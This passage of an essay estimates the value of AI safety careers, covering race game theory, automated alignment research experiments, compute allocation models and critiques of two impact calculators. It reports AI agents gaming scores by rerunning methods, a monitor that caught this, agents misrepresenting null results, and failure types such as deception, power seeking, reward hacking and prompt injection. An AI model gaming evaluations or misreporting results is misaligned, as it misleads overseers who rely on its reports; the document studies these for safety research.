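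Being careful costs A 40 (10 for safeguards and 30 in lost sales) and spares it an expected loss of only 10. The risk that B adds doesn't affect A's choice, because A bears it either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a starker game in which the winner takes everything and a catastrophe hits winner and loser alike. The catastrophe then has no effect on either side's choice, however bad it is. In the game here it still has some effect, because each developer adds some risk of its own. Both developers would be careful if a catastrophe cost each of them more than 400. Legal liability increases a developer's loss from a catastrophe, but a company can't pay out more than it owns.

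Technical research changes how much a developer gives up by being safe. Coordination research can change whether a developer gets caught racing, what happens if it does, and how much it trusts the other developer. The next table shows what one developer receives after various changes. Under the agreement in the last two rows, a developer that races alone has an 80% chance of being caught and receiving a penalty of 50. If both race, the agreement collapses and neither is penalized.

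| Change | Both careful | Racing alone | Careful alone | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 70 | 0 | 30 | Both race |
| Safeguards cost 2 | 48 | 70 | 8 | 30 | Both race |
| Safeguards cost 2, lost sales 5 | 48 | 45 | 33 | 30 | Both careful |
| Agreement | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 | Both careful or both race |
| Agreement, safeguards cost 2 | 48 | 30 | 8 | 30 | Both careful or both race |

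Making safeguards cheaper achieves nothing here on its own, because most of the cost of being careful is lost sales. If research also lets a careful developer keep up with a racing one, being careful becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, and developers don't need an agreement. Anthropic's "Race to the Top" would have a similar effect if customers and recruits reward careful companies, because those companies would then lose less business. The evidence for this is mainly Amodei's own experience. He says that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies soon take an interest in it. He also admits that a leading company speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic's rivals end up racing towards superintelligence as well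 as towards safety standards that he finds inadequate.

With the agreement, each developer prefers to be careful as long as the other is, so each has to trust the other. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, being careful gives A an expected payoff of 40*p*, while racing gives it 30, so A has to be at least 75% sure of B. If safeguards reduce A's payoff by 2 instead of 10, being careful is worth 8 + 40*p*, and A has to be only 55% sure. Less burdensome safeguards made no difference without an agreement, but they make an agreement much easier to keep. They also allow weaker monitoring, which has to catch a lone racer at least 44% of the time, instead of 60%, for the agreement to work.

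Real competitors are rarely equal, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes the gap between leader and laggard in its model of two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, applies the model to Amodei's plan. According to the column, his essay describes an outcome called Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Amodei wants to hold China back with controls on chip exports. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, convincing evidence that advanced systems are dangerous could do more to bring about an agreement than another export rule, and finding such evidence is largely technical work.

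The column also explains why an 80% chance of detection may be optimistic. The test-ban treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Later treaties capped missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference at a company that lets them in, but no one has a way to check a rival state that refuses them access.

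### When success takes both kinds of work

The value of another researcher on each side depends on how the two kinds of success combine. Suppose technical alignment has a 0.6 chance of success and societal alignment has a 0.5 chance, and the two are independent.

A good outcome may need both. Systems that nobody can control are dangerous even in a well-governed world that builds them, and obedient systems are dangerous in a badly governed one. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Or either may be enough. A society with good institutions could refuse to build what it can't control, and well-aligned AI might help people repair their institutions. The chance is then 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.80. Adding 0.01 to one of the two probabilities has these effects:

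| | Technical success rises to 0.61 | Societal success rises to 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed | +0.005 | +0.006 |
| Either enough | +0.005 | +0.004 |

If technical and societal alignment are both needed, the gain from improving one is proportional to the other's chance of success, so effort should go to the weaker side. If either is enough, the gain is proportional to the other's chance of failure, so effort should go to the stronger side. When the chances of success are 0.6 and 0.5, the difference is too small to matter. When they are 0.9 for technical alignment and 0.1 for societal alignment, the difference is ninefold. If both are needed, raising the technical chance by 0.01 adds 0.001 to the overall chance of success, while raising the societal chance by 0.01 adds 0.009. If either is enough, the technical gain is 0.009 and the societal gain is 0.001.

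The calculation also treats the two probabilities as independent, which both the game and the multiplicity thesis contradict. Technical progress may raise the chance of societal success, because cheaper safeguards make agreements easier to keep. It may also lower that chance, because a model that reliably obeys is easier to sell, copy and fight over. If both kinds of success are needed, and raising the technical probability by 0.01 lowers the societal one by 0.01, the combined probability is 0.61 × 0.49 = 0.299, slightly worse than before.

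Slowing down depends more directly on technical work. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too simple for researchers to learn much about dangerous ones. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". On this view, extra time is only as useful as the research done in it, so an agreement that gave the field two more years would mostly postpone the danger if researchers had no good experiments to run.

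### Where the next researcher should go

Amodei's argument favours technical work, at least if some slowing happens. Another advantage is that a researcher can finish useful technical work without anyone's political consent, although a developer still has to adopt the result.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which spent years on technical alignment, came to the opposite conclusion. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication because it thought alignment research extremely unlikely to succeed in time without an international halt. In the example's terms, MIRI puts the chance of technical success close to zero on the present schedule. If a good outcome needs both technical and societal success, societal work also adds almost nothing unless it delays AI long enough to raise that chance. If a halt is enough by itself for as long as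 it holds, as MIRI hopes, nearly all the value lies in getting one. Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely. The two sides disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, and neither can demonstrate its answer.

Michael Dickens, who writes about where donors should give, has also argued for advocacy over research, partly because advocacy receives so much less money. The events of 2026 partly support his view. By December the heads of the leading companies had asked for regulation and published outlines of it, but Congress had passed nothing. More papers recommending regulation seem unlikely to change that, but pressure from voters might. However, 1,100 employees and several chief executives had already applied a great deal of pressure, so one more campaigner may add little. A badly judged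 campaign could also strengthen the charge that safety is a cover for a cartel.

Governance research is most useful where advocates would otherwise ask for something that can't work. The clearest example is a speed limit that nobody can measure, and the antitrust exemption is another. Work on verification looks particularly valuable because better detection helps under almost any agreement, and because few people understand both computer hardware and treaties, as the work requires. McAleese's figure of roughly 500 non-technical staff covers all of policy, governance and advocacy, so far fewer must work on verification.

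For most individuals, though, personal ability will matter more than any of these arguments. If technical alignment has a 0.6 chance of success and societal alignment has a 0.5 chance, and both are needed, then the same increase in probability is worth 1.2 times as much on the societal side. Someone who is twice as good at running experiments as at drafting legislation would do more good running experiments, unless they think the two probabilities are much further apart.

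## Automated researchers, computing power and the value of human work

Skill at running experiments is worth less if an AI system can run the same experiments for a few dollars an hour. By the summer of 2026, AI systems could do this for some kinds of safety research. The value of another human researcher now depends on which parts of the job AI can do, and on whether those parts were limiting the field's progress.

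### Ten failures that agents could fix

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built automated researchers from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. The three work at Anthropic, its fellows programme and UC Berkeley. They had the agents retrain small public models to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
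|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a correct answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request hidden inside a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions planted in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the supplied source doesn't support |
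| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, then five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and posted its score and code for the others to build on. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model or using test data.

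Three to five public benchmarks determined the score. On each one, a method earned the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(score − baseline) ÷ (perfect score − baseline)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method got zero if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

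The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the failures. The participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

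According to the study, this is not a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. Picking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the top one would look about 2.6 standard deviations better than it was, compared with one standard deviation for the best of four human ideas.

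The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An automated researcher used about $4 of model time an hour, while the human researchers earned $150. Five agents running for 6.4 hours cost about $130, while one human idea cost up to $1,200. The $130 excludes the GPUs and the work of building the benchmarks.

The agents did not need a person to suggest the next experiment once people had defined success. Thirty more runs that started from a human idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. But all sixty runs drew on the same survey of literature written by people. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on an approach published in 2023. Removing the survey cut the improvement there from 29% to 21% of what was possible, though this was a single run. People had also chosen the failures and the benchmarks, and agents that worked on only one benchmark found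 methods that didn't carry over to other tests.

### Two questions that agents could not answer

The same model did much worse when nobody had defined success for it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is being given data that no longer resemble what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

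The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Most of the damage came from poor decisions early on. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and then presented the lack of an effect as a finding. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents needed to start again, but they responded by adding caveats. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a bigger budget would probably not have helped.

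A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Humans may also not remain better at judgement for long. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

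### Replacing researchers or multiplying them

Suppose a researcher spends 60% of their time on engineering and 40% on choosing questions and judging results. If AI does all the engineering, the same person can finish 2.5 times as many projects. If AI can do entire projects, output no longer depends on the number of human researchers.

The doubling model gives a rough idea of what this does to the value of one more person. The table starts from McAleese's count of about 1,100 people and 5,600 researcher-years, and assumes that staff numbers stay the same and the risk stays at 10%. It shows the risk, in millionths, that another year of one person's work would remove:

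| | One year from now | Five years from now |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| AI does the engineering | 2.2 | 0.96 |
| AI does whole projects, adding 10,000 researcher-years a year | 0.44 | 0.12 |

When AI helps with engineering, a person's value doubles at first. The advantage then shrinks because everyone else gets the same help and the total amount of work grows faster. When AI does whole projects, people contribute only about a tenth of each year's work, and after five years an additional person's work is worth less than a fifth of what it would have been without automation.

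Both kinds of automation can happen at once, in different parts of the field. A researcher who repairs jailbreaks by hand now competes with an agent that costs $4 an hour, while one who works out how to measure a failure that no benchmark covers gives thousands of agents something to work on. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures often have no benchmark, although some of these failures could become dangerous in more capable models.

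### Who checks the results

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), argues that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. The paper is about tasks that have no clear standard of success and where human judgement is unreliable, such as deciding whether good behaviour in a test is evidence of how a system will behave in the world, or combining many imperfect results into one estimate of risk.

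Automating research makes mistakes harder to find. Training agents to win human approval removes only the errors that people notice. The agents also share training data and often an underlying model, so they are likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

Suppose that ten tests each have a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten pass it is about one in ten million. If there is a 5% chance that they all share a blind spot that lets the model through, the chance that all ten pass it is at least 5%. Adding a thousand tests with the same blind spot would not bring it below 5%, so a person who finds the blind spot is worth more than all of those added tests.

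In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose a mistake, but a mistaken assessment of a very capable AI system might become apparent only after someone had deployed the system.

Independent researchers have an advantage in this work if they use different methods and have no product to release, but shared assumptions can still mislead them. Bowkis and colleagues also expect some AI-written arguments to be too difficult for people to follow, and more human checkers would not solve that problem.

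Deliberate cheating was easier to catch in Anthropic's experiment. A monitor found it in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent had rerun an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. But the experiment had objective scores, and its agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### A model in which safety depends on computing power

Amodei wants developers to spend the time gained by slowing down on safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks where the computing power for that research should come from. Gan models one developer that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At full speed, this developer takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts.

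Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−S). At the starting share, S rises by 0.69 in about eight months, which halves the danger from then on. Adding up the danger over the whole period gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

At full speed this probability is 75%. Gan then lets safety research take computing power from customers, provided that customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value of their services over the 18 months. Giving safety a constant 14.8% of all computing power lowers the probability to 58%. If safety instead starts with more than a third and returns to 5% by the halfway point of capability development, the probability falls to 51% with the same loss to customers.

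Early safety research reduces danger more because it protects for longer. A month of research at the starting rate removes about 8% of the danger still to come, which shrinks from nearly all of the total in the first month to very little in the last. Customers also lose less when the research is done early, because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them then.

If the probability at full speed is 25% instead, the same approach lowers it to 14%. The total danger H roughly halves in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15.

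All of these percentages are consequences of assumed inputs, not measurements of the real risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The productivity of safety research comes from the same example, which judged that stricter safety rules would cut the risk to 40%. Gan treats those rules as a 12-month pause. If safety research is less productive than that, extra computing power achieves less. The result also depends on these inputs:

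- How much customers give up. Allowing them to lose three times as much lowers the 51% to 36%.
- How much learning needs dedicated computing power. The model assumes that half of it doesn't, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Nearly tripling the share, from 5% to 14.8%, therefore speeds up learning by only 36%.
- Whether the danger ends when development does. In one variant where it continues, a fixed allocation with the same loss to customers leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

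The model doesn't include human researchers or independent organisations, so it can't measure what either is worth. But it suggests that a developer's decision about its chips could matter more than a lot of outside research, and that an outsider could be very effective by persuading the developer to move some of those chips early.

### Staff or computing power for outsiders

At $4 an hour each, five agents running all year cost about $175,000, a little less than the $200,000 assumed earlier for a researcher-year. An independent group can therefore choose between hiring one more researcher and running five agents all year, though the agents also need GPUs.

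A group with ten researchers, a list of measurable problems and no computing budget should probably pay for the agents, while one that already has more automated results than anyone can read should hire a person. The unspent budgets in the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that computing power is not always scarcer than human work.

Outsiders may not be able to buy the best agents at any price. If a group gets a model six months after its developer does, and the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, the group's agents can handle tasks only about a third as long as the developer's agents can. Spending more on the older model may not make up for the difference.

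### The bet on mathematics

Some researchers argued in 2026 that AI's growing ability in mathematics would help safety more than capabilities. Developers can improve a model without much theory by trying many things and keeping what works. Safety research has to find methods that work the first time in situations nobody can test, so proofs would be more useful there. If AI gets better at proofs faster than it gets better at AI research, safety may have time to catch up.

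Resolution is betting much of its $160M grant on this idea. It argues that theory gives automated research a second check, because results must hold up both mathematically and in experiments. It also claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". People would choose the problems, and AI agents would do informal mathematics and run tests. Resolution cites AI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, as evidence that the time is right for this approach.

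That conjecture was already a precise mathematical statement, while researchers have not agreed on a definition of an honest AI system that a computer could use in a proof. Resolution admits that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. If so, better proof-finding would raise the value of people who can turn vague worries into exact problems, but there are very few of them. The proofs would also cover only simplified versions of real systems. If theory began to influence how developers build large models, it might also help them build more capable ones.

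*Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, an essay on LessWrong, objects to a related plan to make AI better at the kinds of reasoning that safety research needs. The essay argues that general AI research needs the same skills, so improving them would bring dangerous systems closer and leave everyone else less time. An agent that is good at alignment research may also not be trustworthy enough to do it. These objections are weaker against groups that only use existing models. But Resolution also wants to collect data on how experts choose problems so that models can learn to do it, and that skill would be useful to developers too.

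Two of Resolution's founders, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, co-wrote the paper with Bowkis on why automated alignment could fail. Resolution says it isn't confident that automation will work in time.

### Short timelines and the length of a career

If AI becomes dangerous soon, people will do less safety work before then, so each year of work makes up a larger share of the total. There are also fewer years in which to do it. The next table uses Cotton-Barratt's deadline model, in which the value of a year depends on all the work done before the deadline. It starts from the same 5,600 researcher-years and 1,100 people, keeps the risk at 10%, and leaves out automation. The figures are again millionths of risk removed:

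| Years until the deadline | One year of work, field stays the same size | Working until the deadline, same size | One year of work, field grows 25% a year | Working until the deadline, growing field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 0.72 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 5.4 | 0.017 | 0.35 |

A year of work is worth more with a short deadline, whether or not the field grows. If the field stays the same size, the whole career is still worth less because it ends sooner. If the field keeps growing, a three-year career is worth about six times as much as a twenty-year one, because the field would have around 95,000 people after twenty years. Automated research that arrives late in the period would reduce the value of long careers in the same way.

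Two years of training takes up a fifth of a ten-year career but two thirds of a three-year one. A person who can contribute now therefore has a larger advantage over a student if the deadline is close.

Uncertainty about the deadline is another reason to value early work. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be three or twenty years away. Work done this year will be in time either way, while work done five years from now has only a 50% chance of mattering. Apart from this uncertainty, the deadline model counts early and late work equally, but early work can also shape later work. A good new benchmark could guide automated research until the deadline, whereas fixing a jailbreak by hand this year may only save an agent a few hours next year.

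## Two calculators for the impact of a research career

A student thinking of going into AI safety has to combine the risk, the size of the field, the deadline and the chance of being replaceable into one judgement. Two students have published spreadsheets that try to do this, one in 2022 and one in 2026. Both concluded that the career is very valuable even on sceptical assumptions, and a reader found a mistake in each spreadsheet.

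### Taylor's table of opinions

Jordan Taylor was a doctoral student simulating quantum systems when he posted his table on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022. He wanted to know how much his opinions would have to change before AI safety stopped looking like a good career, so that he wouldn't have to reconsider the choice every time he saw new evidence.

Each column of the table stands for one set of opinions, with the most sceptical on the left. The inputs include the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the chance that it is misaligned by default, the chance that safety research prevents a disaster, the number of people who will work on the problem, and the number of beings who might live in the future. Taylor defined AGI as a system that does most economically useful work better than a very effective person in each field. He put the chance of AGI at about 10% within ten years,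 20% within twenty and 50% within fifty. Most of his sources expected it sooner, but he chose slow timelines because people who expected AGI soon probably didn't need persuading.

Only the leftmost column makes the work look unimportant. Someone who accepts that column believes the field will have plenty of staff, its research is very unlikely to help, and humanity will almost certainly die out soon anyway. Taylor found that much certainty untenable. He also warned that most of the expected value lies outside the median scenario, so the work will probably look less useful in hindsight.

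As one commenter noted, the conclusion depends heavily on the value of the far future, which would also make the impact of work on pandemics or AI policy look enormous. Taylor had compared AI safety with an ordinary job in academia, and he agreed that he hadn't compared it with those other careers.

Taylor's figures describe a random researcher, whose expected contribution is higher than the median researcher's. He used a random researcher because he thought newcomers can't tell in advance how their contributions will compare with others'. A commenter disagreed, arguing that someone with published research and a place in a top doctoral programme can reasonably expect to do better than someone with neither.

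The same commenter objected to the rightmost column, which allowed for as few as 100 people in the field over the following twenty years. Taylor conceded that 100 was probably too low even as a lower bound. McAleese estimated that there were 400 people in the field in 2022 alone, and using 400 instead of 100 divides each person's share of the result by four.

### Average impact in place of marginal impact

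The more important correction concerned how Taylor estimated one person's impact from the whole field's. He gave the alignment community a 10% chance of averting disaster in the cases where AI would otherwise be misaligned, and divided that by the expected number of people in the field. A commenter pointed out that this gives the average impact per person, not the marginal impact of adding one more.

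The commenter suggested spreading the chance of success over doublings of cumulative work, adjusted for quality, with each doubling removing perhaps 5 to 10% of the risk. The 5% in the second calculator comes from this one comment.

The mistake was small. With N people in the field, Taylor's method credits each with removing 0.10/N of the original risk. If the field has already removed a tenth of the risk, the next person in the doubling model removes 0.067/N when a doubling is worth 5% and 0.137/N when it is worth 10%. The commenter had expected results "pretty similar but a bit smaller". The average would have been far more misleading if Taylor had given the field a 50% chance of success. His method would then credit each person with 0.50/N, while the doubling model at 5% would give the next person 0.037/N, about a thirteenth as much.

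Taylor responded by adding a correction factor to his spreadsheet. He assumed that each additional researcher contributes less than the one before, along an exponentially falling curve, and added up the curve between N and N + 1 researchers. To set how fast the curve falls, the spreadsheet asks what would happen if the community were half its size. Let *s* be the share of its present effect that half the community would have. The ratio of marginal to average impact is then approximately

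c ÷ (e^c − 1), where c = −2 ln(1/s − 1)

| Effect of half the community, as a share of the whole (*s*) | Marginal ÷ average impact |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.65 |
| 75% | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.05 |

People may find it easier to imagine losing half the field than to estimate the effect of doubling it. The drawback of the exponential curve is that returns nearly stop as the field grows. If half the community would achieve 75% of the present effect, doubling the community adds only 11%, and no amount of growth can add more than 12.5%. The doubling model has no such limit, so the two curves can give the same estimate for the next researcher's impact and still lead to very different conclusions about whether the field should be ten times as large.

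Another commenter, who said they hadn't read the post, doubted that anyone could write down the real curve. Returns might increase in places. A brilliant researcher could be a hundred times as good as everyone else and still be unable to make AI safe alone, while an organisation built around that person might manage it. Someone who thinks all current work is useless shouldn't expect seven more doublings of it to help, but might have high hopes for a field a hundred times as large and organised differently. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, object more generally that marginal reasoning about charities relies on an empirical assumption about the size of the benefits, which is false in many contexts.

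This objection is strongest when someone knows what a particular team is missing. A student who doesn't know where the jumps in the curve are has to average over the possibilities, which produces a fairly smooth curve. That curve is a reasonable guide for deciding whether to enter the field, but a poor one for choosing a job in it.

### Hazem's calculator, step by step

In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) tried to make every assumption modest, so that the true value would probably be higher than his estimate. He was a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, choosing between AI safety research and starting companies and giving away the profits. He used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively for the calculations and to find sources, and says the judgement calls were largely his own.

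He expressed the answer in donations to the charities that GiveWell recommends. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that looks for programmes, mostly in global health, with strong evidence that they save lives cheaply. These are the calculator's main inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | A forecast that Hazem attributed to the group Samotsvety |
| Risk reduction per doubling | 5% | The comment on Taylor's table |
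| One graduate's work | 1.7 adjusted researcher-years | 3.6 years of work, weighted by expected productivity |
| The whole field's work | About 15,000 researcher-years | No derivation |
| Counterfactual share | 30% | Hazem's judgement |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Birth rates and two guesses |
| Cost of saving a life by donating | $4,000 | GiveWell's range of $3,000 to $5,500 |

The 3.6 years run from graduation in May 2029 to the arrival of AGI around the start of 2033. Hazem ends the career there because he assumes AI will then either solve the problem or kill everyone. He counts each of the first two years as 0.30 of an average researcher's year, each of the next two as 0.70 and any later ones as 0.80. The total is 2 × 0.30 + 1.6 × 0.70, or about 1.7 of an average researcher's years.

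Assuming that the career ends in 2033 probably makes it too short, because AGI may well arrive later. If AGI arrived in 2040, the same graduate would work for 10.6 years, which count as 7.3 adjusted researcher-years. The career's value would rise less than fourfold, because the rest of the field would also have had longer to grow.

The figure of 15,000 researcher-years is plausible. If the field had 1,100 people in 2025, had accumulated 5,600 researcher-years by then, and kept growing at 21% a year, the total would reach about 15,700 by the end of 2030, near the middle of this career. If all work before AGI counts equally, the right divisor is the total at the end of 2032, about 23,000, which would cut the estimate by roughly a third.

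Hazem estimates the number of people at stake by assuming 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity. The expected number of future births is then 3.3 billion ÷ 0.02 = 165 billion. He halves this number because he gives a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would be permanent. Adding the 8 billion people now alive gives about 90 billion.

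### Half the published total

The doubling formula now gives an answer. At 5% per doubling, k is 0.074, so the graduate's work removes this share of the risk:

0.074 × 1.7 ÷ 15,000 = 0.0000084

Multiplying by the 0.75% risk and the 30% counterfactual share gives a reduction in probability of about 0.000000019, or one in 53 million. With 90 billion people at stake, that saves about 1,700 lives in expectation. At $4,000 per life, that is worth $6.8M in donations.

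Hazem reports $13.6M, exactly twice as much. His post doesn't explain the difference, and several slips would produce a similar figure, though none matches exactly. Leaving out the 50% chance that a catastrophe is permanent gives $13.1M. Setting the reduction per doubling to 10% gives $14.0M, and forgetting to adjust the 3.6 years for productivity gives $14.4M.

In his sceptical case, he says that lowering the reduction per doubling to 3% cuts the donation needed to match the career from $5.1M a year to $1M, but the formula gives $3M. In a comment under the post, he gives the model's setting as 7% per doubling, not 5%. If the calculator was set to 7%, and he lowered the risk to 0.38% as well as the reduction to 3%, the result would be $1.05M. So it may have been set to 7% when he wrote that passage. But a 7% setting raises the total only to $9.6M, so it can't fully explain the discrepancy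 in the total.

To convert the total into yearly donations, Hazem also discounts what a donation achieves. If AGI goes well, he expects it to end global poverty within a few years, so most of the children whom donations save would have survived anyway. He lets a donation keep 10% of its value in that case. If AGI causes a catastrophe, a child saved at two dies at about four instead of living another 58 years, so the donation keeps about 3%. At mid-career, he gives a 28.5% chance that AGI has arrived and gone well, 0.2% that it has caused a catastrophe and 71.3% that it hasn't arrived:

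0.285 × 0.10 + 0.002 × 0.03 + 0.713 × 1 = 0.74

A donation therefore keeps 74% of its value. Dividing $13.6M by 0.74 gives $18.4M, and spreading this over 3.6 years gives the published $5.1M a year. The printed inputs, however, give $2.5M a year.

Both figures are far more than most people could ever donate, so the factor of two doesn't change Hazem's advice. But it matters to anyone who wants to use the spreadsheet with other numbers, because they can't tell which input the spreadsheet handles differently from the post.

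### A forecast that nobody made

In May 2026, almost six weeks after the post appeared, a member of Samotsvety with the username jackc asked where the 0.75% had come from. The group's forecast of an AI catastrophe this century, published in 2022, was 25%, and even its most optimistic member gave a figure above 0.75%. Hazem had also cited a Samotsvety forecast of AGI from January 2026 that didn't exist. The group's real one dated from January 2023, and jackc considered it badly out of date.

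Hazem apologised and said he no longer knew where the 0.75% came from. He had probably failed to check it while Claude was finding sources. He added a notice to the post saying that other numbers were probably wrong too and that he now endorsed the calculation only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

Putting 25% into the formula multiplies the career's value by 33, from 1,700 lives to about 57,000, or from $6.8M to $226M. It also changes the discount on donations, because a catastrophe is now much more likely. The mid-career chance that AGI has gone well becomes 21.5%, and the chance that it has caused a catastrophe becomes 7.2%, while the chance of no AGI stays at 71.3%. A donation then keeps 73.7% of its value instead of 74.2%. The change is small because donations lose nearly all their value once AGI arrives, whether it goes well or badly. Matching the career would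 take about $85M a year in donations, or $171M if Hazem's published total were right.

The correction therefore makes the career look much better, and jackc thought the post still held as a conservative estimate. He had not checked all its other sources, but said his independent estimate was close to the corrected spreadsheet's result. Someone who believes the risk is 0.75% can keep the original result, since the error was in the attribution and not in the formula. The episode is a better argument against trusting precise answers, because one wrong citation changed the result by a factor of 33 and readers had been praising the analysis for weeks.

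### Which inputs have evidence behind them

The figure of $4,000 per life has the best support, because GiveWell bases its estimates on field studies. The number of births is also well known. The evidence for the other inputs is much weaker.

There are many forecasts of the risk but no way to check them. Hazem cites a forecasting tournament in which 89 superforecasters, people with strong records on ordinary forecasting questions, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while 80 subject experts put it at 3%. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was 5% and the mean about 9%. Samotsvety's 25% is about 66 times the superforecasters' figure. The estimates also don't all cover the same outcome, since a catastrophe need not kill everyone.

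The productivity weights come from a 1989 study of Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of researchers accounted for about 15% of the output. Hazem assumes that new graduates resemble that half. But its figures describe tenured faculty and count publications rather than progress on a problem. A weight of 0.30 for a new graduate may be about right, but the study provides little support for it.

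Hazem found no measurements of the counterfactual share. He points out that applications to MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold, and he takes this as evidence that an equally good replacement isn't certain. It could equally mean the opposite, because if the number of applicants per job grows by more than 40% a year, the runner-up for each job is probably getting better and the person who gets it is easier to replace. Hazem's reading is right only if most applicants can't do the work, or if the field has too few supervisors to train them. If supervisors are scarce, a graduate who takes a training place keeps someone else out of it.

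Nobody has measured the risk reduction per doubling, and Hazem says it is the input in which he has least confidence. The following table uses the printed inputs and changes the three most uncertain ones:

| Change | Value of the career | Yearly donation to match it |
|---|---|---|
| None (0.75% risk, 5% per doubling, 30% share) | $6.8M | $2.5M |
| Risk of 0.38% | $3.4M | $1.3M |
| Risk of 25% | $226M | $85M |
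| 0.5% per doubling | $660,000 | $250,000 |
| 10% per doubling | $14M | $5.2M |
| Counterfactual share of 5% | $1.1M | $420,000 |
| Counterfactual share of 80% | $18M | $6.8M |
| All three low | $56,000 | $21,000 |
| All three high | $1.2B | $470M |

The extremes differ by a factor of about 22,000. At the bottom, a well-paid professional could do more good by donating to GiveWell's charities.

Hazem argued that rejecting AI safety requires many sceptical beliefs at once, though he admitted that he hadn't looked for the smallest set. Two are enough for someone who could donate $50,000 a year. If a doubling removes 0.5% of the risk and the counterfactual share is 6%, the career is worth only as much as the donations, even with the risk and the number of people at stake unchanged. Counting only people now alive and assuming that a doubling removes 1% of the risk is also enough.

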